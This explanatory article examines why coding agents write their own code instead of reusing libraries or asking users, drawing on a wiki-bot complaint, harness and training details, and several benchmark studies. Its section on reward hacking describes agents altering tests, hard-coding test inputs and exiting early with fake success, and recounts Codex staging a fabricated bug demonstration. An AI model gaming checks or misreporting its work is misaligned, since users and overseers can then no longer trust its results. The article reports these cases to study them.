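# Why coding agents build their own tools instead of reusing libraries or asking

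## What does it mean for a coding agent to build, reuse or ask?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a task. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI are popular examples. When an agent needs a parser, a cache or a login system, it can build one by writing new code or reuse existing code. If the task is unclear about what the user wants, the agent can also ask. Some users complain that agents write their own code when a well-known library would work, and guess at requirements that a short question would have clarified.

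Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Within seven weeks, a complaint about the model by firef1y1203, *Claude rewrites 3,000 lines of Python instead of importing existing libraries*, had reached the news aggregator Feedbagel. A developer had given the model the small task of fixing typos on Fandom wikis, which are fan-written encyclopedias of games and television series that run on the same software as Wikipedia. By the end of the day, the model had written about 3,000 lines of Python. According to the complaint, this code reimplemented two Python libraries, pywikibot and mwparserfromhell, as well as Wikipedia's list of typo corrections, and the model never searched the web for existing tools.

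None of the three is obscure. Pywikibot's copyright line runs from 2008 to 2026, and the framework includes ready-made classes for building bots. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, shows a script that opens a wiki page and changes its text in a few lines. Wikipedia's *Help:Creating a bot* describes Pywikibot as the most popular framework of its kind and tells bot writers they don't need to start from scratch. It also says that bots running on a framework the community already maintains win approval far more easily, so reuse has a benefit beyond saving effort. Mwparserfromhell parses wiki markup so a program can distinguish a template or a link from ordinary prose. The typo list consists of regular expressions, search patterns that can each match a whole family of misspellings, and *Using Wikipedia's AutoWikiBrowser for Basic Typo Cleanup of Random Pages* (2025) explains how an editor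 can run them over random articles.

Instead of using these, the model wrote, among other things, a 122-line markup stripper and a typo dictionary. The dictionary's 18 entries are a poor substitute for the list that Wikipedia's editors have built up over years.

Still, this is one user's account of one session. The two pieces that the summary itemises make up a small part of the 3,000 lines, so the extent of the duplication rests on the user's judgement. Some custom code may have been unavoidable, because a wiki about an invented world is full of invented names, and rules written for an encyclopedia could mistake those for errors. Users also sometimes prefer building to reuse. In *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, a second user likewise remarks that Claude Code does not encourage reuse, but prefers to write small tools with AI anyway because adapting somebody else's codebase takes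 longer.

### The three choices

In the wiki job, building meant writing the markup stripper by hand. The stripper is an example of custom code, which here means code that an agent writes for a function that a known tool or library already provides. Every project also needs some logic that nobody has written before, and that does not count as custom code.

Reuse comes in two kinds, and the obstacles to them differ. An agent can install an outside package, which then becomes a dependency: something the project relies on and has to keep up to date. For that the agent must recall or discover that the package exists, and it needs a network connection and often the user's permission. Alternatively, it can call code that is already in the project, such as a date-formatting function that a colleague wrote last year. That needs no installation and no permission, but the agent has to find the function,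 perhaps among thousands of files, and recognise that it fits. If it fails to, the project ends up with two versions of the same logic, and a later fix to one may never reach the other. An agent could be good at one kind of reuse and poor at the other. The wiki case bears only on outside packages. (A programming language's standard library falls in between, since its code comes from outside the project but is already on the machine.)

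Asking means checking with the user what the task requires. The agent could have asked the developer with the typos whether the wikis follow British or American spelling, or whether a bot was already in place. An agent can fill many gaps itself by reading the project. If every existing page uses British spelling, for example, it doesn't need to ask which to use. A question is worth asking when the agent can't find the answer by exploring.

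How readily an agent asks depends partly on its instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, gives two opposite sample instructions. One tells the model that when the user's intent is unclear, it should infer the most useful likely action and proceed, using its tools to find missing details. The other tells it not to change files until the user explicitly requests changes.

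Many coding agents ask the user to approve risky commands, but these permission prompts are separate from questions about what the software should do. A user may click through a dozen prompts in an hour without being asked any such question.

### The model and the harness

The language model in a coding agent only takes in text and returns text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else and supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that, in Claude Code's documentation, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison describes this arrangement as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

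Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, sets out the loop formally. In plain terms it goes like this:

1. The harness opens a history that contains the user's task, and sends it to the model together with a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns a response. This may include a tool call, for instance a request to open a file or run a command.
3. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the history and sends the longer history back to the model.
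4. When a response contains no tool call, the harness treats it as the final answer and stops.

Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the entire conversation each time. Most harnesses define a dozen or more tools. They also start each session with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It can be hundreds of lines long.

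All three choices pass through this loop. Installing pywikibot takes one command, and searching the web for "Python library edit wiki" takes one call to a search tool, if the harness offers one. Writing 3,000 lines by hand takes many file edits. Unless the harness supplies a tool for asking, a question to the user is a response without a tool call, so the loop stops until somebody replies.

So a habit seen in an agent may come from the model, the harness or both, and a complaint about "Claude" is often about Claude in a particular harness. The harness can make a large difference to results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test on 50 mobile programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. That is roughly one success against six, too few to give the sixfold ratio much weight.

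### How developers train the model

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, including a lot of public code. The pretrained model can continue a half-written function but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on worked examples. In preference training, human raters, or a model standing in for them, compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at tasks whose results can be checked, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely.

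The order of these stages varies, and the leading companies publish few details. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents one complete recipe from Amazon. The team first fine-tunes a public base model of 106 billion parameters on about nine million examples. Coding-agent trajectories (full records of an agent's actions and observations on a task) make up 6% of those examples but nearly 20% of the text that the model learns to produce. Six rounds of reinforcement learning follow, including one for coding agents. Preference training comes last because the team considers its reward the easiest to game.

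In the coding-agent round, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. It earns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the final result.

The tasks usually come from real projects. Suppose a library for handling dates crashed on years before 1900 until a volunteer fixed it. The developers of a training set restore the code from just before the fix and give the agent the original bug report, but not the tests that show whether the bug is gone. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of another coding model, calls tests "fail-to-pass" if they fail on the old code and must pass on the agent's version. It calls tests "pass-to-pass" if they already pass on the old code and are used to check that the agent hasn't broken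 anything else. As Gui notes, passing these tests only approximates the real objective, a correct fix.

Such rewards are the norm for this kind of work. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that most systems for repairing issues in whole repositories base rewards mainly on whether the patch passes its tests, and they recommend other signals only as supplements. There are exceptions. SWE-RL, one of the systems in their survey, scores a patch by its resemblance to a known solution instead of running it. The KAT-Coder developers filter training trajectories by how the agent behaved as well as by whether it passed.

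A reward based only on test results may well encourage the habits in the wiki complaint, but the Amazon figures are a reason not to assume that it causes all of them. Chang and colleagues' model solved 65.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository issues, before the coding-agent round and 67.8% after it. The model therefore had most of its skill at such work before that round. Some of that skill presumably came from the fine-tuning trajectories, many of which other models had generated, and a preference for custom code could have come from them too.

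### Over-building, guessing and reward hacking

Three kinds of unwanted behaviour are easy to run together, because each can leave a user with code that nobody asked for.

An agent over-builds when it does the task but writes needless code. The wiki case looks like this, as do the habits that Anthropic describes in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which "have a tendency to overengineer" by creating extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that the user did not request. These cases differ in that the typo fixer needed some way to strip markup, and the complaint is that the model wrote one by hand, whereas an abstraction that serves no purpose should not exist at all. Anthropic's warning also does not name Opus 4.7, the model in the wiki case, and the guide advises readers to treat a remark about a named model as measured on that model.

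An agent guesses when it fills a gap in the request without telling the user. In *Nobody Told Me I Was Building the Wrong Thing*, a user who wanted a plugin to summarise journal entries recalls once saying "orchestrator" as a placeholder. A task manager passed the word on as a specification, and the coding agent took it to mean a system that would consult several AI models and reconcile their answers. The plugin also ended up with an "insight prioritization engine". Much of the result was also over-building, but the guess came first, and one question about the word would probably have prevented it. The user accepts part of the blame because they had no precise goal. If a guess turns out to be right, the user may never learn that there was a gap.

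Reward hacking is a different kind of failure, in which the agent has not done the task but its work scores as though it had. Gui lists known methods: altering or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the specific test inputs, and exiting early with a success signal. Something similar can happen in everyday use, where a person's approval takes the place of the score. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* recounts how OpenAI's Codex produced a convincing video of a bug, with the feature working before a certain change and broken after it. When the user tried to reproduce the bug by hand, they found that Codex had staged the demonstration in an artificial browser environment.

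An agent can over-build or guess without intending to deceive. An agent that writes its own markup stripper leaves it in plain view, and one that takes "orchestrator" literally may have misread the request. The staged video is harder to describe without the language of deception, but the definition of reward hacking does not depend on intent either. On Gui's account, training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, whether it is a trick or a real solution.

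Over-building and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic warns in a single sentence that Claude may focus too much on making tests pass and may write helper scripts where standard tools would work. For example, an agent might write its own parser when a good library is available. This is over-building if the parser handles every valid file, and reward hacking if it contains a branch for the exact strings in the test file. A parser that covers only the cases the agent thought of is harder to classify, and all three parsers could pass the same tests.

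## How often do agents write what a library already provides?

To measure how often agents write what a library already provides, someone has to give an agent many requests that it could meet by either writing its own code or using a library, and count how often it does each. Amplifying, a firm that studies which software products coding agents choose, has published several such counts since February 2026.

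### Claude Code's picks in 2,430 runs

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Claude Code on four new projects: a project-management website, a Python data-processing service, an invoicing app that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool for deploying software. They wrote 100 requests, with five phrasings for each of 20 categories such as databases, payments and login. No request named a tool. Some asked for a recommendation ("i need a database, what should i use") and others were instructions ("add user authentication").

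Some categories didn't apply to some projects, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each worked through all of them three times, for 2,430 runs. Ong and Vikati wiped the agent's changes after every request, so no run could build on an earlier one.

A separate Claude Code agent then read each answer and extracted the main tool. It identified a main tool in 2,073 answers, and in 252 of those (12%) the tool was custom code.

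The share varied widely by category. Custom code made up 69% of the picks for feature flags, which let developers turn a feature on for only some users. For login systems, it was 48% overall and 100% in the Python project. It was around 20% each for monitoring, email, live updates, forms and caching (storing results for reuse). In eight categories, Claude Code never wrote its own version. It chose GitHub Actions for 94% of the pipelines that test and deploy code automatically, and Stripe for 91% of the payment systems.

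In Ong and Vikati's study, 88% of the picks were named tools, so its headline that agents "build, not buy" overstates the result. Custom code does come top of the overall count, but only because they pool it across 12 categories and compare the total with products like GitHub Actions that compete in just one, as they acknowledge. Custom code came first in three of the 20 individual categories. Amplifying, the firm behind the study, described the same data differently in July, when its *What Fable Actually Chooses* said that the February edition had found "a model that buys".

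### What counted as custom code

The 100% figure for Python login is the most striking and the most misleading, because it counts answers as custom even though they relied on existing libraries. They used passlib to hash passwords and python-jose to handle signed login tokens, the tasks where it is easiest to make a dangerous mistake. Claude Code wrote the code that ties the libraries together instead of using a hosted login service.

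Many of the other alternatives were also paid services. When Claude Code responds to "add feature flags" by writing a configuration file, the usual alternative is LaunchDarkly, which requires an account and charges for use beyond a certain size. Many developers would prefer the file. Forms are closer to the wiki case, because the most common choice, React Hook Form, is a free library that an agent can install with one command. Custom code accounted for 20% of the choices in that category.

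The named tools weren't all outside packages, either. They include the cache built into the Next.js web framework and plain files on the local disk. So the 12% and the 88% don't correspond exactly to building and reuse.

The labels are also imperfect, since Claude classified Claude's own answers. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the "custom" labels by hand and judged about 80% of them correct. If the same share of all 252 were correct, roughly 200 would remain, or 10% of the picks. Checking "custom" labels can't reveal the opposite error, where an answer is labeled with a product's name although the agent mostly wrote its own code.

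The percentages leave out 357 runs without an identifiable pick. In 136 of them, Claude Code asked a clarifying question, for example about how many background jobs the developer expected to run. In another 68, it asked for permission to proceed. In the rest, it named no tool, returned almost nothing or misread the request. Leaving these runs out makes a large difference for feature flags, where only 80 of 135 runs produced a pick. The 55 custom systems are 69% of the feature-flag picks but 41% of all feature-flag runs.

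Chance also affects the choice of tool. When a model got the same request in the same project three times, it chose the same tool each time in 73% of cases overall and in 53% of cases involving feature flags.

Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells benchmarking and other products to companies that want coding agents to find and use their tools, and a headline saying that agents prefer to build their own could attract such customers. That is a reason to rely on the counts rather than the headline, but it doesn't make the counts wrong, and Ong and Vikati published their prompts, raw answers and analysis code.

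### The rerun on newer models

The firm later gave the same requests to Opus 4.8 and to Fable 5, then the most powerful Claude model on general release. Each model completed 810 runs. Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable 5's identifiable picks (163 of 761) and 20.5% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5.

| Custom code as a share of picks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
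|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |

The overall rise looks solid. Fable 5 gave an identifiable pick more often than the earlier models did, which could have distorted the comparison, but the rise is nearly the same as a share of all 810 runs, from 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 20.1% for Fable 5. Two models with the same training cutoff also had rates within a percentage point of each other.

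Amplifying adds that the rise holds inside individual categories, but its numbers are less consistent there. Of the six categories it breaks down by model, only caching and monitoring rise at every step. Authentication dips before it rises, and forms peak with Opus 4.8. Email starts at 32% and ends at 34%. Feature flags were already at 66% with the oldest model and reached only 71% with Fable 5. The samples are also small. For example, Fable 5's 57% for caching is 16 out of 28 picks.

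Caching is the clearest example of the change. Asked to "add caching" to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that many applications use as a shared cache. Fable 5 wrote a small cache that keeps its data in the program's own memory and deletes entries after a set time, although all 16 of its hand-written caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement. The model was probably not the only thing that changed between measurements, because the older models ran in February and Opus 4.8 in June, and Claude Code went through new versions in between.

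### How much the wording matters

A single percentage for feature flags hides that whether Fable 5 built its own system depended heavily on whether the developer mentioned a service. Across five phrasings of the request, 32 of the model's 45 picks were custom systems. One phrasing asked which feature flag service to use, and the model named PostHog, an analytics product that includes flags, in all nine runs. All 32 custom systems came from the 36 runs of the other four phrasings, a rate of 89%.

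The habit extends beyond Anthropic's models. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, with Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, on 60 requests in 12 categories across five projects. Ong reviewed all 1,470 answers by hand. Custom code came to 28% for Codex and 33% for Claude Code.

The difference between that 33% and the 13.7% that Opus 4.6 scored in the earlier study doesn't show that the model changed within weeks. Most of the categories are different, and Ong used a broad rule that counts any answer containing actual code as custom, whatever tools its text mentions. In at least one run, the agent also had little choice. Codex wrote a system of user roles and permissions for the Next.js project, then reported that it couldn't reach npm, the registry from which JavaScript projects download packages.

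The surrounding ecosystem also affects whether agents reuse a permissions library. In four of the five projects, both agents wrote their own permission systems 53% to 93% of the time. The fifth project used Rails, a web framework for Ruby, and there Codex chose an existing library, Pundit, 80% of the time and Claude Code 73%. Both agents seem willing to use a permissions library when the framework has an established one.

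Custom code is almost absent from the firm's comparison of Chinese and American models. For *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 1,860 answers in July from Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, each running in its own maker's harness. Their tables list the five most common picks for each model and category, and custom code appears only once, at 10% of Sonnet 5's English answers about code hosting. This is weak evidence that Sonnet 5 builds less than its predecessors, because the study was limited to categories in which Western and Chinese vendors compete, and typical requests asked outright which service to use, which implied that the user would buy one.

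### Tasks built around a package

Amplifying's studies mostly compare custom code with services. A count by Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, bears more directly on libraries, although they were studying a different problem. YUL is a tool that stops coding agents from installing outdated package versions. To test it, they took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six software ecosystems and had a coding agent write a one-line task around each package without naming it. One task is to create a Python project that does "heavy numerical array and matrix computations", which an agent could do by installing the NumPy library or by writing the arithmetic itself.

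Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 did not declare the expected package in 34 of 180 runs (19%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in OpenCode, did not declare it in 40 of 180 (22%). Sharma and colleagues treat these as runs in which the agent implemented the feature itself, and excluded them because a project with no dependency can't have an outdated one.

The average again combines very different rates across task types. Opus 5.5 did not declare the expected package in 34 runs: 21 in JavaScript (70% of the JavaScript runs), nine in Python (30% of the Python runs) and four in Rust. It declared the expected package in every Go, Java and GitHub Actions run.

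The 21 JavaScript runs probably come from the same seven tasks, since each of the three rounds had exactly seven such runs. Some of the most-downloaded JavaScript packages are also tiny helpers that other packages depend on, and modern JavaScript has built-in features that can replace some of them. An agent that skips one of those may well have made the better choice. Sharma and colleagues counted how often agents did without a popular package but did not assess the quality of the replacement code, so it is unclear how often the agents should have used the package.

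### What agents do in existing projects

All the studies so far put agents in test projects with little code. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) looked at established projects instead. They analysed 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. The pull requests came from five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot, and were made to 1,832 public projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub.

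They searched the changed lines for new dependencies and for imports, the lines that make a library available to a file. Of the pull requests, 29.5% added at least one import, but only 1.3% added a dependency. The dependency rate was 6.1% in C#, 2.8% in Python, 0.2% in Go and 0.1% in TypeScript and JavaScript.

Agents appear to reuse libraries a good deal. Nearly 22% of the pull requests imported an outside package, many times more than added a dependency, so agents were presumably using packages the project had already installed. The packages they did add were mostly for testing and development, such as pytest in Python, and less often for user-facing features. The next section covers whether agents also reuse the project's own functions.

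Most changes to a mature project, such as correcting a date format, don't need a new library, so the 1.3% doesn't prove that agents avoid new libraries. Twist and Zhang suspect that agents hold back partly because they struggle to install packages, and they contrast the figure with common practice among human developers. They also say there is no established baseline for how often a developer should use a library, and they leave open whether agents "quietly reimplement functionality".

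The 1.3% may also be too low. Twist and Zhang extracted imports and dependencies by pattern matching because the data contain only fragments of files. They checked 100 changes per language by hand, but they acknowledge that the method can miss cases. They found a new dependency in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few given how freely developers in those languages install packages.

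In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) drew on the same collection and found 53,277 changes to dependency lists in 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Of those changes, 45%, or about 24,000, added a package, compared with 2,128 in Twist and Zhang's count. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap, so at least one of the counts must be quite inaccurate.

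Singla and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a comparison with people. Their collection includes 6,618 pull requests by people, with 63,785 dependency changes. That is an average of 9.6 changes per pull request, about six times the agents' average of 1.6. But the researchers don't know whether people and agents were working on similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. A few very large pull requests can also skew an average like this. Twist and Zhang found that, among agents, a few pull requests that set up whole new projects accounted for much of the variety in added packages.

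### Needless imports

In an older paper, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) found models doing the opposite of what the wiki developer complained about. The study tested eight models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 Python tasks. The models wrote self-contained answers, with no project to read and no commands to run, so they were not working as agents.

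The models relied heavily on a few famous libraries, especially NumPy. The reference solution didn't use NumPy in 305 of the tasks, but at least one answer did in 192 of those. Each task drew 24 answers, three from each model, so this count doesn't measure how often individual answers used NumPy. The researchers put the share of needless use at up to 45%. Qwen-2.5-Coder once even imported TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks, when asked for the initial code of a database project.

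This result is partly due to the main prompt, which told the models to use an external library. Twist and colleagues also tried less strict versions and saw similar preferences among libraries. A reference solution without NumPy also doesn't prove that NumPy was a bad choice, as there are usually several reasonable ways to write a short program.

Even with those caveats, the result is evidence against the idea that language models inherently prefer to write everything themselves. A model writing a self-contained answer can import a library in one line, while an agent in a real project also has to install it and deal with any installation failure. The eight models are also several generations older than Fable 5, so these studies can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of training. But if newer agents have become more willing to write their own caches, they did not inherit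 the habit from models that avoided libraries.

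## Do agents reuse the code already in a project?

The pull requests that Twist and Zhang searched show which packages agents imported, but not whether agents reused the project's existing helper functions or wrote duplicates.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five programming tasks each, set in five established Python libraries, including seaborn, which draws statistical charts. The study tested four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) in two harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is minimal and only lets the model run shell commands. The eight combinations of model and harness made 3,000 attempts at a task, or "turns", in total.

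### How RepoReuse works

To measure reuse, researchers need to know which functions an agent could have reused. Ma and colleagues therefore generate each task automatically around functions chosen in advance. A program maps which functions in a library call which others. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, follows these calls to pick a few related functions, then writes a task based on them and a reference solution that has to call them. The task description never names the functions, so that an agent can't find them with a simple text search.

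Each turn starts a new session, so the agent has no memory of previous ones, but the files it wrote stay in the project. From the second turn on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier turns. The task description lists and explains the functions the agent has already written and encourages the agent to reuse them. On average, the agent can reuse about two library functions and two or three of its own in each of these turns.

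Ma and colleagues then compute three measures:

- **Reuse rate:** of the existing functions that the reference solution calls, the share that the agent's code also calls directly. The library's functions and the agent's own get separate rates.
- **Recall:** of the same functions, the share whose code the agent opened during the turn. Opening a single line is enough.
- **Duplicated-chain rate:** the share of chains in which the agent has re-implemented at least one of these functions so far. A function counts as re-implemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that it calls, ignoring Python's built-in ones. The measure skips functions that call fewer than three others.

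Suppose the reference solution for one turn calls four existing functions, two from the library and two that the agent wrote earlier. The agent calls one of each kind and writes its own code for the other two. It has called two of the four, so its reuse rate is 50% overall and for each kind.

Now suppose the agent opened both of its own functions but only one of the library's, the one it called. Its recall is 100% for its own code and 50% for the library's. It never found the other library function, but it read one of its own functions and didn't use it. If that function calls five others and the new code calls four of them, the overlap is 80%, and the chain then counts as duplicated for the rest of the test.

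A reuse rate below 100% is not always a fault. The reference solution is only one way to do the task, and an agent that uses a function indirectly, by calling another function, gets no credit for reusing it. The duplication measure can also miss copies, for example if an agent rewrites a function and all its helpers from scratch.

### Finding code and using it

The table averages the eight configurations. The second row is calculated from the separate results that Ma and colleagues give for each configuration.

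| | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own relevant functions called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents went on calling library functions almost as often as before, despite the drop in the first row. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents picked up the calls from their own earlier code. An agent that can see a working call may not need to open the function again.

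Failing to find code still partly explains why agents don't reuse library functions. Configurations that viewed at least 900 lines of code per turn opened 47% to 61% of the relevant functions, while those that viewed fewer than 700 opened 35% to 42%. Agents were also more likely to call a function if they had opened it.

When the relevant functions were the agents' own, every configuration opened at least 98.9% of them but left between 13.6% and 33% unused. Viewing a single line counted as opening a function, but the task description had already given each function's location and purpose. Failure to find the code therefore can't explain much of why these functions went unused.

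In one seaborn chain, for example, the model was DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the best of the four at reuse. In the fourth turn, it wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. The fifth task required summaries of centred values and listed that function. The model read the function's full source, then wrote the conversion, grouping and centring again. Its solution passed all ten tests but took 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution. The old function was a little awkward to build on because it returned plain tuples rather than a table, but the reference solution used it.

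Once a chain contains duplicated logic, it stays that way, so the share of duplicated chains can only rise. If every turn carried the same 13.8% risk as the first, independently of the others, about 52% of chains would contain duplicated logic after five turns (1 − 0.862⁵), which is very close to the 50.8% that Ma and colleagues found. Duplication builds up, but we can't conclude from these figures that agents duplicate more in each successive turn.

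Agents used their own functions less as a chain went on, which is better evidence that they get worse along the way. This use fell by 8 to 24 percentage points in all eight configurations. But the tasks differ from turn to turn, and the later ones may be less suited to reuse.

### What happens when the agent gets a list

Ma and colleagues also varied what the task description included about the agent's earlier work, using one configuration, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. One version had no such information, the standard version listed the functions, and a third included the full source code of everything the agent had written. The files stayed in the project in all three.

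| | No information | List of functions | Full source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own relevant functions called | 30.0% | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| Duplicated chains by the fifth turn | 89.3% | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Tests passed | 72.4% | 71.9% | 70.2% |

The list more than doubled reuse of the agent's own functions, while the full source code did no better than no information. But the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse those functions, and the other two versions had only a general line about reusing existing modules where it made sense. The gain could come from the list, the encouragement or both, so the result doesn't show that agents need a short summary of the code more than the code itself. The comparison between full source code and no information doesn't have this problem, since neither version included the extra sentence.

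With the list, however, the agent opened about half as many files per turn (13.5 instead of 27.7) and called fewer of the library's functions (50.5% instead of 58.9%). It seems to have relied on the list instead of exploring, but the list covered only the agent's own code.

### Reuse and correct solutions

Configurations that reused more code also tended to solve more tasks. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode called 75.7% of the relevant library functions and passed every test in 72.3% of its turns. For Qwen3.7-plus in the same harness, the figures were 50.5% and 30.4%.

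Within a configuration, the connection between reusing code and passing tests largely disappears. The list of functions raised Qwen3.7-plus's use of its own code by 38 points, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates also barely changed over the five turns, while duplication grew.

These findings are compatible if a more capable model is better at both reusing code and solving tasks, without the reuse causing the success. With only four models, the pattern across configurations is weak evidence for any causal claim. Reusing library functions could still help with correctness, since Ma and colleagues designed the tasks to depend on internal conventions that those functions already follow. The list test shows that an agent can duplicate much more or much less of its own code with almost no effect on its test results. A later section covers what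 this means for training on such results.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tried to detect the problem by checking the structure of the code as well as running tests. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, three of them about reuse, and tried 23 model configurations on each. The configurations passed 31.9% of their attempts at the reuse tasks, but that average is close to meaningless because 22 of the 23 passed the same task and none passed either of the other two.

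One of the failed tasks was to add a new way to enter a filter, such as "status=open, priority=3", to a project that can already read and validate filters. A good solution passes the text to the existing code, though it is tempting to write a second parser. Solutions also had to pass ordinary tests, so some may have failed because their code was broken rather than duplicated. Zhu and colleagues write that 16 configurations produced working code with the wrong structure in the other failed task, but their table lists none. About half of the configurations were not agents, and those that were could read files but not run commands.

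### How duplication grows when agents extend their own code

RepoReuse has agents add code to a mature library. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has them start with an empty folder and keep building on their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then has to add other languages and new kinds of search. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

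None of the 15 models solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also measured "verbosity", the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. Verbosity rose in about three quarters of the runs. Duplication caused nearly all of the increase. It grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%.

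On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 both duplicated code and wrote its own replacement for a standard module. Its first version read command-line options with argparse, a standard Python module for that purpose. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced argparse with a hand-written loop containing a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options. The program's main function had grown from 38 lines to 240.

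Agent code had an average verbosity of 44%, compared with 19% for 473 open-source Python projects. Agents probably do write more verbose code, since only 18 of those projects exceeded the agents' average, but the size of the gap is less certain. The researchers drew many of their patterns from wasteful code that agents had written, so the measure is better suited to detecting agents' bad habits than people's. They also compared new programs that agents had written in a few sessions with projects that people had maintained and cleaned up.

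When Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models which wasteful habits to avoid, initial verbosity fell by 28% to 36%. In most cases the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the models fully passed slightly fewer checkpoints on average.

### Copying a pattern without calling the function

Agents that duplicate code still pay attention to the code around them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, found that agents imitate nearby code very closely. The researchers built a small task-management web service and asked four agents to add a feature that returns a single task. Each test involved a choice between two equally good ways for the feature to work, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. They tested six such choices and ran each agent 15 times per choice, for a total of 360 runs.

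When the agents had no similar code to look at, they made the same choices, such as returning the ID as a number, in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing features did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 runs. They did so partly because the task description told them to follow the conventions of the existing code.

Where code was located affected whether agents followed it. When the three files that dealt with tasks used one pattern and the three that dealt with projects used the other, agents took the pattern from the task files 96% of the time. With the patterns swapped, they took the pattern from the project files only 4% of the time. Yet all the project files had appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context in the 45 runs that the researchers checked for this, and in 22 of those runs the model wrote explicitly about the conflict.

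Zhu and colleagues measured whether agents imitate a pattern, which is different from calling an existing function. An agent that writes a new feature in the same pattern as the one next to it can repeat ten lines that both could have shared. Close imitation may therefore cause some of the duplication found in the other benchmarks, though none of these studies tests that.

A written instruction could stop agents from imitating existing code. When every existing file used the unwanted pattern, agents used the wanted one in 59 of 60 runs if they had a written rule specifying that pattern and giving it priority. They used it in 38 runs with a code example and in none without guidance. Similarly, in RepoReuse, a short description with a line of encouragement had more effect than complete source code.

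### Duplication in real projects

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) is the only direct comparison of how much agents and people duplicate code in real pull requests. It covers 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, a popular Python framework for building AI agents. A model turned each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes got similar lists even when their text differed. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any function it added and any function already in the project. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153.

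The large gap doesn't mean that agents duplicated nearly twice as much code. The score is the highest similarity found across many comparisons, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score high, whoever wrote it. High similarity can also be legitimate, for instance when two functions have to follow the same interface.

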